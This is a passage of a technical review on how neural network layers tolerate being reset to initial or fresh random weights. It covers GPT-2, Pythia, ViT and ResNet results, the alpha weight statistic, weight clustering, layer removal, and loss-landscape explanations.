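| Feed-forward, first | 15.4 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 26.3 |
| Feed-forward, second | 6.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Position or patch embedding | – | 31.8 | 35.0 | 79.0 |
| Output layer | – | – | – | 79.0 |
| *Accuracy before any reset (%)* | *47.7* | *39.1* | *43.9* | *79.1* |

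Within a block, resetting the first feed-forward matrix hurt performance most in all four models. Resetting the embeddings did far more damage. ViT-Base fell to chance performance after a reset of either the layer that turns patches into embeddings or the output layer. When random numbers replaced the learned ones that mark each token's position in the GPT-2 models, GPT-2 predicted only 7.3% of tokens correctly.

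The query-key-value matrices of GPT-2 Large are the most robust matrices in the table. The standard error implies that their accuracy loss varied by only about 0.2 points across all 36 blocks and ten draws, apparently without exception. GPT-2 Large lost less accuracy than GPT-2 for every type of matrix inside the blocks. This agrees with the results for image and speech networks, where larger models had more robust layers. But GPT-2 Large also has three times as many blocks, so each matrix is a smaller part of the model. Pythia-1B has the most weights of the three language models and was the least robust, but it has only 16 blocks and differs from the GPT-2 models in design and training data. The number of weights alone therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness.

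### Which blocks are sensitive

These averages say little about how the damage is distributed. Suppose one of $n$ blocks loses $a$ points when its matrix is reset and every other block loses $b$. The mean loss $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ are then

$$m = b + \frac{a-b}{n}, \qquad s = (a-b)\,\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}.$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ shows what this extreme case would look like for the reported figures. The standard deviations come from the published standard errors.

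| Matrix | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Loss in one block | Loss in each other block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first feed-forward, re-randomized | 4.2 | 9.2 | 35 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, first feed-forward, re-randomized | 2.1 | 6.7 | 42 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-1B, second feed-forward, re-initialized | 6.6 | 10.6 | 47 | 3.9 |

In each case, the figures fit a model in which resetting one block destroys nearly all accuracy and resetting many others has little effect. This reading is plausible, but other distributions of the damage would fit too. It fails for the first feed-forward matrices of Pythia, where resetting one block would have to remove more accuracy than the model has, so the damage must come from several blocks.

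The first block of GPT-2 is probably the most sensitive to resetting. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) reset one whole feed-forward network at a time in a 12-block GPT-2 and in ViT-Base. They call this reinitialization, but they drew new weights, so this report's term for it is re-randomization. In both models, resetting the first feed-forward network did by far the most damage, and resetting a middle one tended to do more than resetting a late one. They published these results as plots.

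The ViT-Base results of Mason-Williams and colleagues don't fit as well. If the first block accounted for all the damage, the average loss from resetting a first feed-forward matrix could be at most 79.1 ÷ 12, or 6.6 points, but the actual average was 26.3. This may be because they reset single matrices, which can do more harm than resetting the whole feed-forward network. The two experiments also used differently trained copies of the model.

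Tran and colleagues ran a further test on five text datasets, resetting one arbitrarily chosen feed-forward network in each model. Three of the datasets are for classifying film reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries, and the other two are for language modeling.

| Dataset | Loss, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 → 0.65 | 87.5 → 68.8 |
| AG News | 0.28 → 0.60 | 90.5 → 76.6 |
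| DBPedia | 0.19 → 0.30 | 93.8 → 87.5 |
| EnWik8 | 0.97 → 1.31 | – |
| Penn Treebank | 4.52 → 6.97 | – |

The paper describes the damage as modest, with loss rising by about 0.1 to 0.3. That is roughly true of the first four datasets, but the loss on Penn Treebank rose by 2.45, which multiplies perplexity by more than 11. The damage on IMDB wasn't modest either, because the reset took accuracy halfway to the 50% expected by chance with two classes. The exact accuracies for IMDB and DBPedia, before and after the reset, are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that they come from a small number of examples. Because the choice of block was arbitrary, the differences between datasets may partly reflect which block was reset in each model.

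In a smaller experiment, the early part of a transformer was also more sensitive. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, scrambled parts of DistilBERT, a six-block model trained to find names of people, places and organizations in text. They tested the position embeddings, both feed-forward matrices of the first and last blocks, and the output layer.

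One kind of scrambling kept only the share of positive weights in a layer, which makes it close to a re-randomization. It had reduced small image classifiers to chance, but DistilBERT still performed reasonably well. Another kind kept the sign of every weight and shuffled only the sizes, which had almost no effect in the later layers. Both kinds harmed early layers more. Jankowski and colleagues attribute the tolerance of random weights to the skip connections. They tested no blocks between the first and the last, so their results don't show whether sensitivity falls steadily with depth or drops after the first block.

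### Comparison with image networks

Parts of the pattern from image networks carry over to transformers. Most transformer blocks behave like the robust blocks of the 2019 ResNets, which tolerated both kinds of reset. The output layer of ViT-Base fails with fresh random weights, as the final layer of those ResNets did. Transformers also resemble the plain stacks in having a sensitive start followed by more tolerant layers, although resetting the upper layers of a plain digit network to fresh values ruins it.

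A ResNet is sensitive to resetting at each point where its shape changes. These transformers have no such points because they keep the same shape from the first block to the last. Not all transformers have sensitive early layers, either. In the large speech Conformer, the higher layers were more often critical.

The final layer of a ResNet tolerated a return to its initial weights. The same test is still missing for Pythia's output layer, because the Pythia experiment covered only matrices inside the blocks. The output layer's initial values are public, so anyone could run the test.

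### Whether a weight statistic can replace the test

Judging layers by resetting them requires running the model on data many times. Judging a layer from its weights alone would be easier, and Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether a popular statistic called alpha can do this. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed the theory behind alpha, and other researchers have since used it to decide how much to prune each layer of a language model.

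Alpha describes the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix. Each eigenvalue is the square of how much the matrix stretches its input in one direction. If the number of eigenvalues near a value $\lambda$ falls off roughly as

$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha},$$

then a small $\alpha$ means that a few directions are much stronger than the rest. According to the theory, well-trained layers have an alpha between 2 and 6, while a higher value indicates too little training. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't affect alpha, because it depends only on ratios between eigenvalues. That gives it an advantage over simpler measures such as the largest eigenvalue, which the ReLU rescaling described earlier can change at will.

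In the trained Pythia-1B, alpha averaged 4.8. After re-initialization, the average for each type of matrix was between 22 and 29, and after re-randomization it was between 23 and 34. None of the 128 reset matrices fell in the supposedly good range, whether or not the model still worked.

Alpha also poorly predicted which resets did the most damage. Its strongest rank correlation with accuracy was −0.67, for attention output matrices reset to fresh weights. The theory predicts a negative correlation, but when the same matrices were reset to their initial weights, the correlation was +0.17. For the second feed-forward matrices after re-initialization, alpha appeared to explain 56% of the variation in accuracy, but the rank correlation was only −0.25. A single matrix with an extreme result could produce that combination, and the figures for these matrices suggest there was one.

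Pythia is a weak test of whether alpha distinguishes the two resets, since they had nearly the same effect on accuracy. In the digit classifiers, which are a better test, the two resets had very different effects on accuracy, yet alpha had a similar distribution after both. Its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.05.

In Pythia, alpha separated trained matrices from reset ones, so it can detect training in a layer. A high alpha for a reset matrix is correct in that sense, because the matrix is untrained. But people who use alpha for pruning need to know whether the network depends on that training. Even as a test of training, alpha has limits, since about 17% of 10,000 untrained 512-by-512 matrices had an alpha between 2 and 6. It is also doubtful that the eigenvalues follow a power law, because for 59 of Pythia's 64 matrices, a statistical test did not show whether a power law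 or an exponential curve fitted better.

### Keeping the order of the weights

A full reset removes everything a matrix has learned. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* describes a way to remove only part of it. The method sorts each matrix's weights into groups of similar values, often 32 groups, and replaces every weight with its group's average. This alone raises the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B only from 8.64 to 9.08. The experimenter can then change the shared values in one matrix while keeping each weight in its group.

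Suppose four groups have the values −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and a random draw gives 0.2, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. Assigning the new values in the order drawn changes the most negative group from −0.3 to 0.2. Sorting them first gives −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so any weight that was larger than another is still at least as large as that other weight.

The table gives perplexity after several changes to a feed-forward matrix in layer 10, counting from 0. The new random values came from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original weights.

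| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Compressed Llama 3B | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.08 | 12.32 | 27.52 |
| New random values, sorted | 9.17 | 12.46 | 28.35 |
| New random values, unsorted | 9.76 | 20.98 | 43.92 |
| Old values, exchanged between groups at random | 20.67 | 460.2 | 3,151 |
| All weights moved to random positions | 9.82 | 13.37 | 43.02 |

Replacing the weights did little harm in any of the three models when the new values kept the order of the old ones. This replacement is much milder than a reset, however, because connections generally keep their relative strength, which preserves much of the effect of training.

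The operation in the last row is the closest to re-randomization, since it destroys all information about which connection had which weight. In Llama and SmolLM2, it did about as much harm as unsorted random values. This makes sense if putting a matrix in the wrong order destroys most of the learned information, even though its weights are still in groups.

Exchanging the old values between groups was far worse than moving the weights to random positions, which suggests that something besides lost learning caused the damage. Most weights belong to a few groups near zero. Giving one of those groups an extreme value makes a huge number of weights large, and in Llama the variance of the weights rose more than fivefold. A separate test confirms that variance matters. Replacing the size of each shared value with its square root keeps the values in the same order, but raised Llama's perplexity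 to 1,160. Scaling the result back to the original mean and variance lowered perplexity to 9.09.

The signs of the weights mattered less than their order. Shifting all the values slightly, so that some changed sign but none changed rank, left Llama's perplexity at 9.13. Keeping the signs and scrambling the order raised it to 9.56, although that change also tripled the variance.

The damage also depended on depth. In Llama, unsorted random values raised perplexity to 2,260 when placed in layer 1, to 9.76 in layer 10 and to 47.3 in layer 30, the second to last. With sorted values, perplexity was 11.3, 9.17 and 10.0 for the same layers. The middle layer was the most tolerant, whereas Tran and colleagues found middle feed-forward networks more sensitive than late ones. In SmolLM2, the late layer was the most sensitive, and the early and middle layers were about equally tolerant.

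Three layers per model are too few to settle the question, and the result of a single random draw can be misleading. In the compressed Llama model, the same kind of unsorted replacement in the same matrix gave a perplexity of 20.98 in one table and 13.22 in another.

### Removing and reordering layers

Resetting a transformer layer to random weights should have much the same effect as removing it if the reset layer's output is small, but researchers have rarely run both tests on the same model.

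Bhojanapalli found that vision transformers can tolerate the removal of almost any single layer, even though their later layers are useful. These layers change the representations of individual patches only a little, but they gather information into an extra token that the model uses to classify the image.

In language models, the effect of removing a layer depends heavily on the task. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a greedy search that removes whichever layer leaves accuracy highest on a validation set for the task. Removing one layer from Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on a set of hard school math problems from 39% to 59%. Some of that gain could come from the model following the required answer format more often, because a program extracts the final answer from the text. However, accuracy also rose on multiple-choice tests scored by the probability of each answer.

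Models could lose more layers before falling below their original accuracy when tested on general knowledge questions than when tested on hard math problems. Naim and colleagues also tried choosing which layers to remove by how similar their representations were, a common sign of redundancy. On one set of science questions, removing two layers chosen this way lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 58.5%. Choosing by perplexity led to similar losses. Ranking layers by how much resetting them raises perplexity may therefore not show which layers matter for a particular task.

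Reordering keeps all the trained weights but gives each moved layer an input from a different point in the network. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) tried this on pretrained language models in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. Performance declined gradually when they shuffled or reversed the middle layers, and declined more when they replaced the middle layers with copies of a single layer. The middle layers therefore seem able to use one another's outputs, though they don't all do the same job. This may help explain why resetting a middle layer often has only a mild effect, since later layers can still use an input that lacks one layer's contribution.

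### A false result at the ends of SmolLM2

Wietrzykowski's study of SmolLM2-135M shows how an error in one test can spread to the next. It lists the first and last layers as redundant, although neither has two neighbors to average. The most likely explanation is that the program left these two layers unchanged.

The noise test contradicts the label for both layers. Adding noise with half the standard deviation of the weights to the first layer raised perplexity from 22.6 to 38.6, while adding it to the last layer raised perplexity to 1,289. Of the 13 layers tested with noise, only layer 11 produced a higher perplexity than the last.

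Wietrzykowski then changed all nine layers labeled redundant at once. Setting their weights to zero raised perplexity to 15.5 million, and of the changes tried, only shrinking the weights by a tenth did little harm. Wietrzykowski concludes that redundant layers make small corrections whose direction the model depends on. But the paper's list labels exactly nine layers redundant, including the first and last. Zeroing the last layer alone might have ruined the model, so the experiment is weak evidence about the other seven.

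The claim that two "anti-layers" make the model worse is also weakly supported. Adding noise to layers 14 and 17 lowered perplexity to 19.4 and 18.5, but the test set had only ten sentences, and the noise may have helped only on those. Averaging the neighbors of layer 14 made the model 5% worse.

The neighbor average may also exaggerate how critical some layers are. Using it in layer 10 raised perplexity by 9,871%. In the weight-clustering experiments on the same model, randomly shuffling all the weights of one feed-forward matrix in that layer raised perplexity by only 56%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the shuffling changed only one of the layer's seven matrices and the test text was different. Re-randomizing all of layer 10 and testing on a longer text would show how much of the damage came from the averaging.

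## Why some layers tolerate large changes and others do not

No single explanation accounts for all the layers that tolerate a reset. In plain networks, the upper layers still work when reset to their initial weights but fail when reset to fresh ones, while many residual and transformer blocks tolerate both resets about equally well. Five candidate explanations predict different results for the two resets.

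| Explanation | Re-initialization | Re-randomization |
|---|---|---|
| The layer hardly moved during training | Harmless if the movement was small | No prediction |
| Robust layers have a different weight spectrum | Damage depends on the spectrum | Same damage as re-initialization |
| Lower layers adapted to the layer's random starting weights | Harmless in upper layers, harmful in the first | Harmful in every layer |
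| A skip connection carries the signal past the layer | Harmless in blocks with an identity skip connection | Harmless in the same blocks |
| The network is so wide that its weights move very little | Costs one layer's share of what the network learned | Harmful |

### Distance from the initial weights

Resetting a layer that hardly changed during training should have little effect, and the journal abstract by Zhang and colleagues reports that many robust layers hardly changed. To test whether this explains their robustness, Zhang and colleagues used two measures of how far each layer had moved. The first was the length of the change divided by the square root of the number of weights, which gives a typical change per weight. The second was the largest change in any single weight.

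In the digit network, neither distance had an obvious link to robustness. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR10, the robust upper layers had a smaller typical change, but some of their weights had moved a long way. The two measures can disagree because one weight hardly affects the average of a large layer. In a convolution with 2.4 million weights, moving a single weight by 1 raises the typical change by less than 0.001. In a 50-layer ResNet, critical layers had moved slightly farther than robust ones, but the link was weak, and it was no longer clear after training with batch normalization and weight decay. All these findings come from comparing heatmaps by eye, without a correlation coefficient.

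In their 18-layer ResNet, Chatterji and colleagues tried a third distance, the operator norm of the change, which is the most the change can stretch any input. It didn't separate critical from non-critical modules either.

There is a mathematical reason why no cutoff on distance could work for every network. Suppose we apply the ReLU rescaling described earlier to a network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights $W_1$ by a positive constant $b$ and dividing the next layer's weights $W_2$ by $b$. The output stays the same. If we then reset the rescaled layer to its initial weights $W_1^0$, the two layers compute

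$$\frac{1}{b}\,W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^0 x).$$

This is $1/b$ times what they would compute after the same reset without rescaling. Dividing every class score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so accuracy after the reset is the same too. But rescaling changes the layer's distance from its initial weights, $\lVert W_1 - W_1^0\rVert$, to $\lVert bW_1 - W_1^0\rVert$, which we can make as large as we like by increasing $b$. Suppose the initial weights have length 8 and training added a change of length 6 at right angles to them. With $b = 10$, the distance rises from 6 to about 94, but the layer is as robust as before.

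Ordinary training doesn't rescale layers this freely, so distance may still be informative for networks trained in the same way, as it seems to be for VGG16.

Some of the extra damage from re-randomization could come from distance alone, because fresh weights are usually farther from the trained weights than the initial weights are. In the digit classifiers of Mason-Williams and colleagues, the initial weights of a 512-by-512 layer have a length of about 13. Two independent draws of that length are nearly at right angles, so they are about 18.5 apart. If training barely moved the layer, re-initialization moves it back only a very short distance, while re-randomization moves it about 18.5.

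The same problem affects the hybrid layers, which kept the sign of each initial weight but had new random magnitudes. If the magnitudes came from the same uniform distribution, a hybrid layer would be at a distance of about 9 from the initial weights, half as far as a fully random layer. Hybrids may work better because they preserve the signs, or because they are closer to the initial weights.

### The spectrum of the weights

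A weight matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and together they form its spectrum. Chatterji and colleagues compared the spectra of a critical and a non-critical module at several points in training and found that they looked similar.

A matrix's singular values don't specify which inputs it stretches or where it sends them. In the two-layer example, swapping the two rows of the trained first layer leaves its singular values unchanged but makes both answers wrong.

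The spectrum also can't explain why the two resets differ. In a large layer, the initial weights and a fresh draw have nearly the same spectrum, yet they gave accuracies about 86 points apart in the fourth layer of the digit classifiers. (Alpha, which failed to predict the damage in Pythia-1B, comes from the spectrum as well.)

### Adaptation to a random layer

The two resets had sharply different effects in the digit classifiers, which fits the idea that lower layers adapt to the random weights above them, as the first layer did in the two-layer example.

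The first layer has no trained layer below it to reshape its input. If it is reset to its initial weights, the layers above receive features unlike those they received at the end of training. This would explain why the first layer is critical and why VGGs have their critical layers near the input. The final linear layer of the ResNets is also consistent with this explanation, since the networks tolerated resetting it to its initial weights but not giving it fresh ones.

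In the fine-tuned chest X-ray networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, the output layer is critical, which is also consistent with adaptation. This evidence is only indirect, because fine-tuning also changes how much the output layer itself has to learn.

Adaptation can't be the main reason for robustness in Pythia-1B, where fresh weights did hardly more harm than the initial ones.

### A route around the layer

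Skip connections can explain why both resets do little harm in the same block if the block's output is small compared with what the skip connection carries around it. They do not explain why some blocks with identity skip connections were sensitive in the 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, or why resetting the first feed-forward matrix in a transformer block did more damage than resetting the others.

A skip connection can also create solutions in which a weight doesn't matter at all. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, studied a linear network with three layers of one weight each. With input and target both equal to 1, it reaches zero loss when

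$$w_3 w_2 w_1 = 1.$$

No weight can be zero, and once any two are fixed, the third can have only one value. With a skip connection around the first two layers, the condition becomes

$$w_3(w_2 w_1 + 1) = 1.$$

Now $w_1 = 0$ and $w_3 = 1$ solve the problem for every value of $w_2$, so resetting $w_2$ at such a solution would do no harm. Without the skip connection, the network has four separate regions of minima. This line of solutions joins two of them, leaving three. The example shows that a skip connection makes such solutions possible, but not that training a large ResNet leads to them.

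### Small weight changes in very wide networks

The weights of a very wide network barely move during training, but these small changes can still contain everything the network has learned. For these networks, theory approximates the trained output as the initial output plus a contribution from each layer:

$$f(x;\theta^T) \approx f(x;\theta^0) + \sum_{k=1}^{D} J_k(x)\,(\theta_k^T-\theta_k^0).$$

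$J_k(x)$ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in layer $k$. Resetting layer $d$ removes its term from the sum. If four layers contribute equally to the correct class's lead over the other classes, resetting one leaves three quarters of that lead, so the prediction usually stays the same. Resetting all four restores the untrained network, even though no weight moved far during training.

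This theory fits the findings that upper layers become more robust as networks get wider, and that layers that are robust when reset one at a time can fail when reset together. It doesn't explain the sharp break after the first layer of the digit network, unless that layer contributes far more than the others. The theory may also not apply to a network of that size. Zhang and colleagues describe it as covering networks that are infinitely wide, or whose width grows as a polynomial in the number of training examples and the input size. The digit network has 256 units per layer and 60,000 training images.

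Re-randomization harms such a network more because it moves the layer so far from its starting point that the approximation no longer holds. It can also change how the output responds to the other layers' weights.

Adaptation and skip connections explain most of the image results, adaptation in plain networks and skip connections in residual blocks. Neither explains why two blocks with the same structure can tolerate resetting differently. This difference probably depends on the direction in which a reset moves the weights.

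### Steep and flat directions

We can treat a layer's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A reset moves the layer from its trained point to another point in one long step. Suppose a layer has only two weights, and $a$ and $b$ measure how far each is from its trained value. With the other layers fixed, let the increase in loss be

$$L = 100a^2 + 0.01b^2.$$

| Position $(a, b)$ | Distance from trained weights | Increase in loss |
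|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 25 |
| (0.05, 8) | 8 | 0.89 |
| (0.6, 8) | 8.02 | 36.64 |

A step along $b$ can be 100 times as long as a step along $a$ for the same increase in loss. If we treat any increase below 1 as harmless, a layer that started at (0.05, 8) is robust to re-initialization, while one that started at (0.5, 0) is critical, even though it started 16 times closer to its trained weights. Replacing the first layer's weights with a fresh random draw at (0.6, 8) raises the loss by more than 1, although this point is only slightly farther from the trained weights than the initial weights are.

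Flatness usually means that small steps around the trained weights raise the loss only a little. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reset may be a much longer step, from the trained weights back to their initial values. The solution in the example isn't flat, because a small step along $a$ raises the loss substantially, yet the layer tolerates a step of length 8. In a real network, the loss can also change shape farther from the trained weights, so small steps may not reveal damage that appears only after a long one.

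Rescaling changes flatness as well as distance. If we measure the first weight in new units, $a' = 100a$, its term becomes $0.01a'^2$, which looks as flat as the term for $b$. Rescaling a ReLU layer stretches its weights similarly. Mason-Williams and colleagues recount that Dinh and colleagues used such rescaling to build networks that compute the same function but differ greatly in flatness. Later researchers developed flatness measures that rescaling doesn't affect.

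Re-initialization tests a single point, so a layer that tolerates it may still be sensitive to changes in other directions. The upper layers of the digit networks, for example, tolerate re-initialization but fail at typical random points. Ten successful draws of new random weights are much broader evidence, but they could still miss a steep direction in a large layer. Suppose a layer has one weight like $a$ and 9,999 like $b$. A step of length 1 in a random direction would raise the loss by only about 0.02 on average, because only a tiny part of the step goes along $a$. A step of the same length entirely along $a$ would raise it by 100.

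### Steps toward another trained network

Real layers show this difference between random and chosen directions. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks and moved one layer of the first toward the matching layer of the second, leaving the other layers alone. For comparison, they moved that layer the same distance in random directions and averaged the loss over several tries.

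In vision transformers trained on CIFAR10, random changes did much less harm than equally large changes toward the other network. Likewise, in an 18-layer ResNet without batch normalization, moving some layers all the way to the other network's weights raised the loss considerably, while random steps of the same length did not. Even random steps as long as the distance between the two complete networks caused high loss in only one layer, so the length of a step doesn't explain the damage.

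The ResNet layers that were sensitive to the other network's weights were also the ones that Zhang and colleagues had found critical. This suggests that the two tests pick up some of the same steep directions. Adilova and colleagues note that in earlier reset experiments on vision transformers, the most critical layers were the normalization layers and some layers that were also sensitive in their own test.

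A layer can tolerate a good deal of random noise and still fail when it is re-randomized, because noise is added to the trained weights, whereas re-randomization discards them and draws new values.

Local flatness did matter somewhat for these longer steps. In the vision transformers, the loss rose more slowly when the network receiving the new layer had been trained with a larger step size or with a method designed to find flat solutions, though the comparison used only three pairs of networks. In a preliminary test with MobileNet, a small convolutional network, fewer layers were sensitive on CIFAR10 than on CIFAR100, which agrees with the earlier finding that easier tasks leave more layers robust.

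Moving a layer only halfway toward the other network, by averaging their weights, was much safer. Averaging all the layers of two ResNets raised the loss substantially, but averaging any single layer didn't, even when the networks had started from different random weights. When Adilova and colleagues averaged more and more layers, starting from the input or from the output, the increase in loss came mainly from the middle layers. A 12-layer language model also tolerated averaging most single layers. The main exception was an output layer that shared its weights with the input embeddings, so averaging it changed both ends of the model.

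### Why halfway is so much safer

Adilova and colleagues prove that in a linear network with squared loss, the loss along a straight line is convex (it curves upward, like a bowl) if only one layer moves. For such a network, their formula also shows how damage grows when a layer moves back toward its initial weights. Let $s$ be the share of the layer's training that we undo, and let $\Delta$ be the damage from a full reset. If training reached a minimum, then

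$$L(s) = L_{\text{trained}} + s^2\Delta.$$

Undoing half of the training causes a quarter of the damage of a full reset, and undoing a tenth causes 1%. In this simple case, the curvature at the trained weights along this line exactly determines the damage from a full reset. This rule does not hold with ReLUs, but Chatterji and colleagues measured a steady rise in error along the same kind of line in ResNet-18, which is at least compatible with a convex loss.

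A convex loss can still be high. Adilova and colleagues' smallest example shows this with a network that has two weights and loss $(1 - w_1w_2)^2$. The weights (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both give zero loss, and the table shows what happens when we move the first pair toward the second.

| Change | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 2) | 0 |
| Average both layers | (1.25, 1.25) | 0.32 |
| Average the second layer | (0.5, 1.25) | 0.14 |
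| Replace the second layer | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.56 |
| Average the first layer | (1.25, 2) | 2.25 |
| Replace the first layer | (2, 2) | 9 |

Averaging only the second layer is safer than averaging both, but averaging only the first is worse. Adilova and colleagues conclude from their theorem that changing a single layer creates no barriers. This conclusion is too strong if a barrier means a loss higher than that of the two trained networks. Convexity keeps the loss at the midpoint of the line no higher than the average of the losses at its two ends, but one end is a mixed network with a replaced layer, which may perform very badly. The theorem therefore helps explain why moving a layer partway does less harm than replacing it, but not why so many layers in real networks can be averaged safely.

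In the same network, a curve of zero loss can connect two minima even when the loss is high on the straight line between them. All the minima lie on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, so the weights can move from (0.5, 2) to (2, 0.5) at zero loss if both change together. On the straight line between (0.1, 10) and (10, 0.1), the loss reaches about 600 at the midpoint. Zhao and colleagues show that symmetries such as ReLU rescaling produce such connecting curves, and that the loss on the straight line between two minima can be arbitrarily high. A reset can't follow such a curve, because it changes one layer while the others stay fixed.

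### Directions that training used

In small digit classifiers, the effect of a change to the weights depended on whether it lay in the directions in which training had moved them. Adilova and colleagues trained two fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST for 50 epochs, saving the initial weights and the weights after every epoch, for a total of 102 points. The "training space" contains all linear combinations of these points, and the "null space" contains all directions at right angles to it. The researchers added noise of length 0.001 to 10 in each space and measured test loss.

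In experiments that changed one layer at a time, noise in the null space did a lot of damage in every layer. Noise in the training space did a lot of damage in the first layer, less in each later layer and almost none in the last. The pattern was the same with either of two other nonlinear functions in place of the ReLU.

This closely resembles the effect of resets on digit networks. Re-initialization moves a layer back to its initial weights. That step lies in the training space, because the initial and trained weights are both among the saved points, and it harms the first layer most. Re-randomization ruins every layer, and the step to a fresh draw lies almost entirely in the null space. Noise in both spaces covered the same range of lengths, so the extra distance of a fresh draw probably isn't the only reason it does more damage.

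The connection is an inference, since Adilova and colleagues didn't reset any layers in this experiment. Their results also differ between architectures. Almost any random direction in a large layer lies in the null space, yet random changes did little harm in the ResNet and the vision transformers. Layer size may be part of the reason, since a change of length 10 alters each weight by about 0.04 in a 256-by-256 layer but by only about 0.007 in a convolution with 2.4 million weights. Skip connections may also help.

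### Tolerance and recovery

Because no training follows a reset, the test measures how much change a network tolerates, not whether it would recover from the change.

An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so after being disturbed. A computer running gradient descent can meet this definition, since it may still reach a good solution after someone overwrites the current weights. A trained network on its own doesn't, because nothing changes its weights after training stops.

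Training can take longer to undo a change that a layer tolerates well than one it tolerates poorly. For example, gradient descent might minimize the loss $100a^2 + 0.01b^2$ with a step size of 0.005. If a reset moves $a$ to 0.5, the loss rises by 25, but a single step brings $a$ back to zero. If a reset moves $b$ to 8, the loss rises by only 0.64, but after 1,000 steps $b$ is still about 7.2. The layer tolerates the change in $b$ because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, which also makes the gradient small and recovery slow.

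A robust layer therefore shows that good solutions extend far from the trained weights in at least one direction, but it does not show whether training would return to the old weights. To measure recovery, an experimenter would have to resume training after the reset and record how long the network takes to return to its original error. The experimenter should also check where the weights end up, because the network might regain its accuracy with a different solution.
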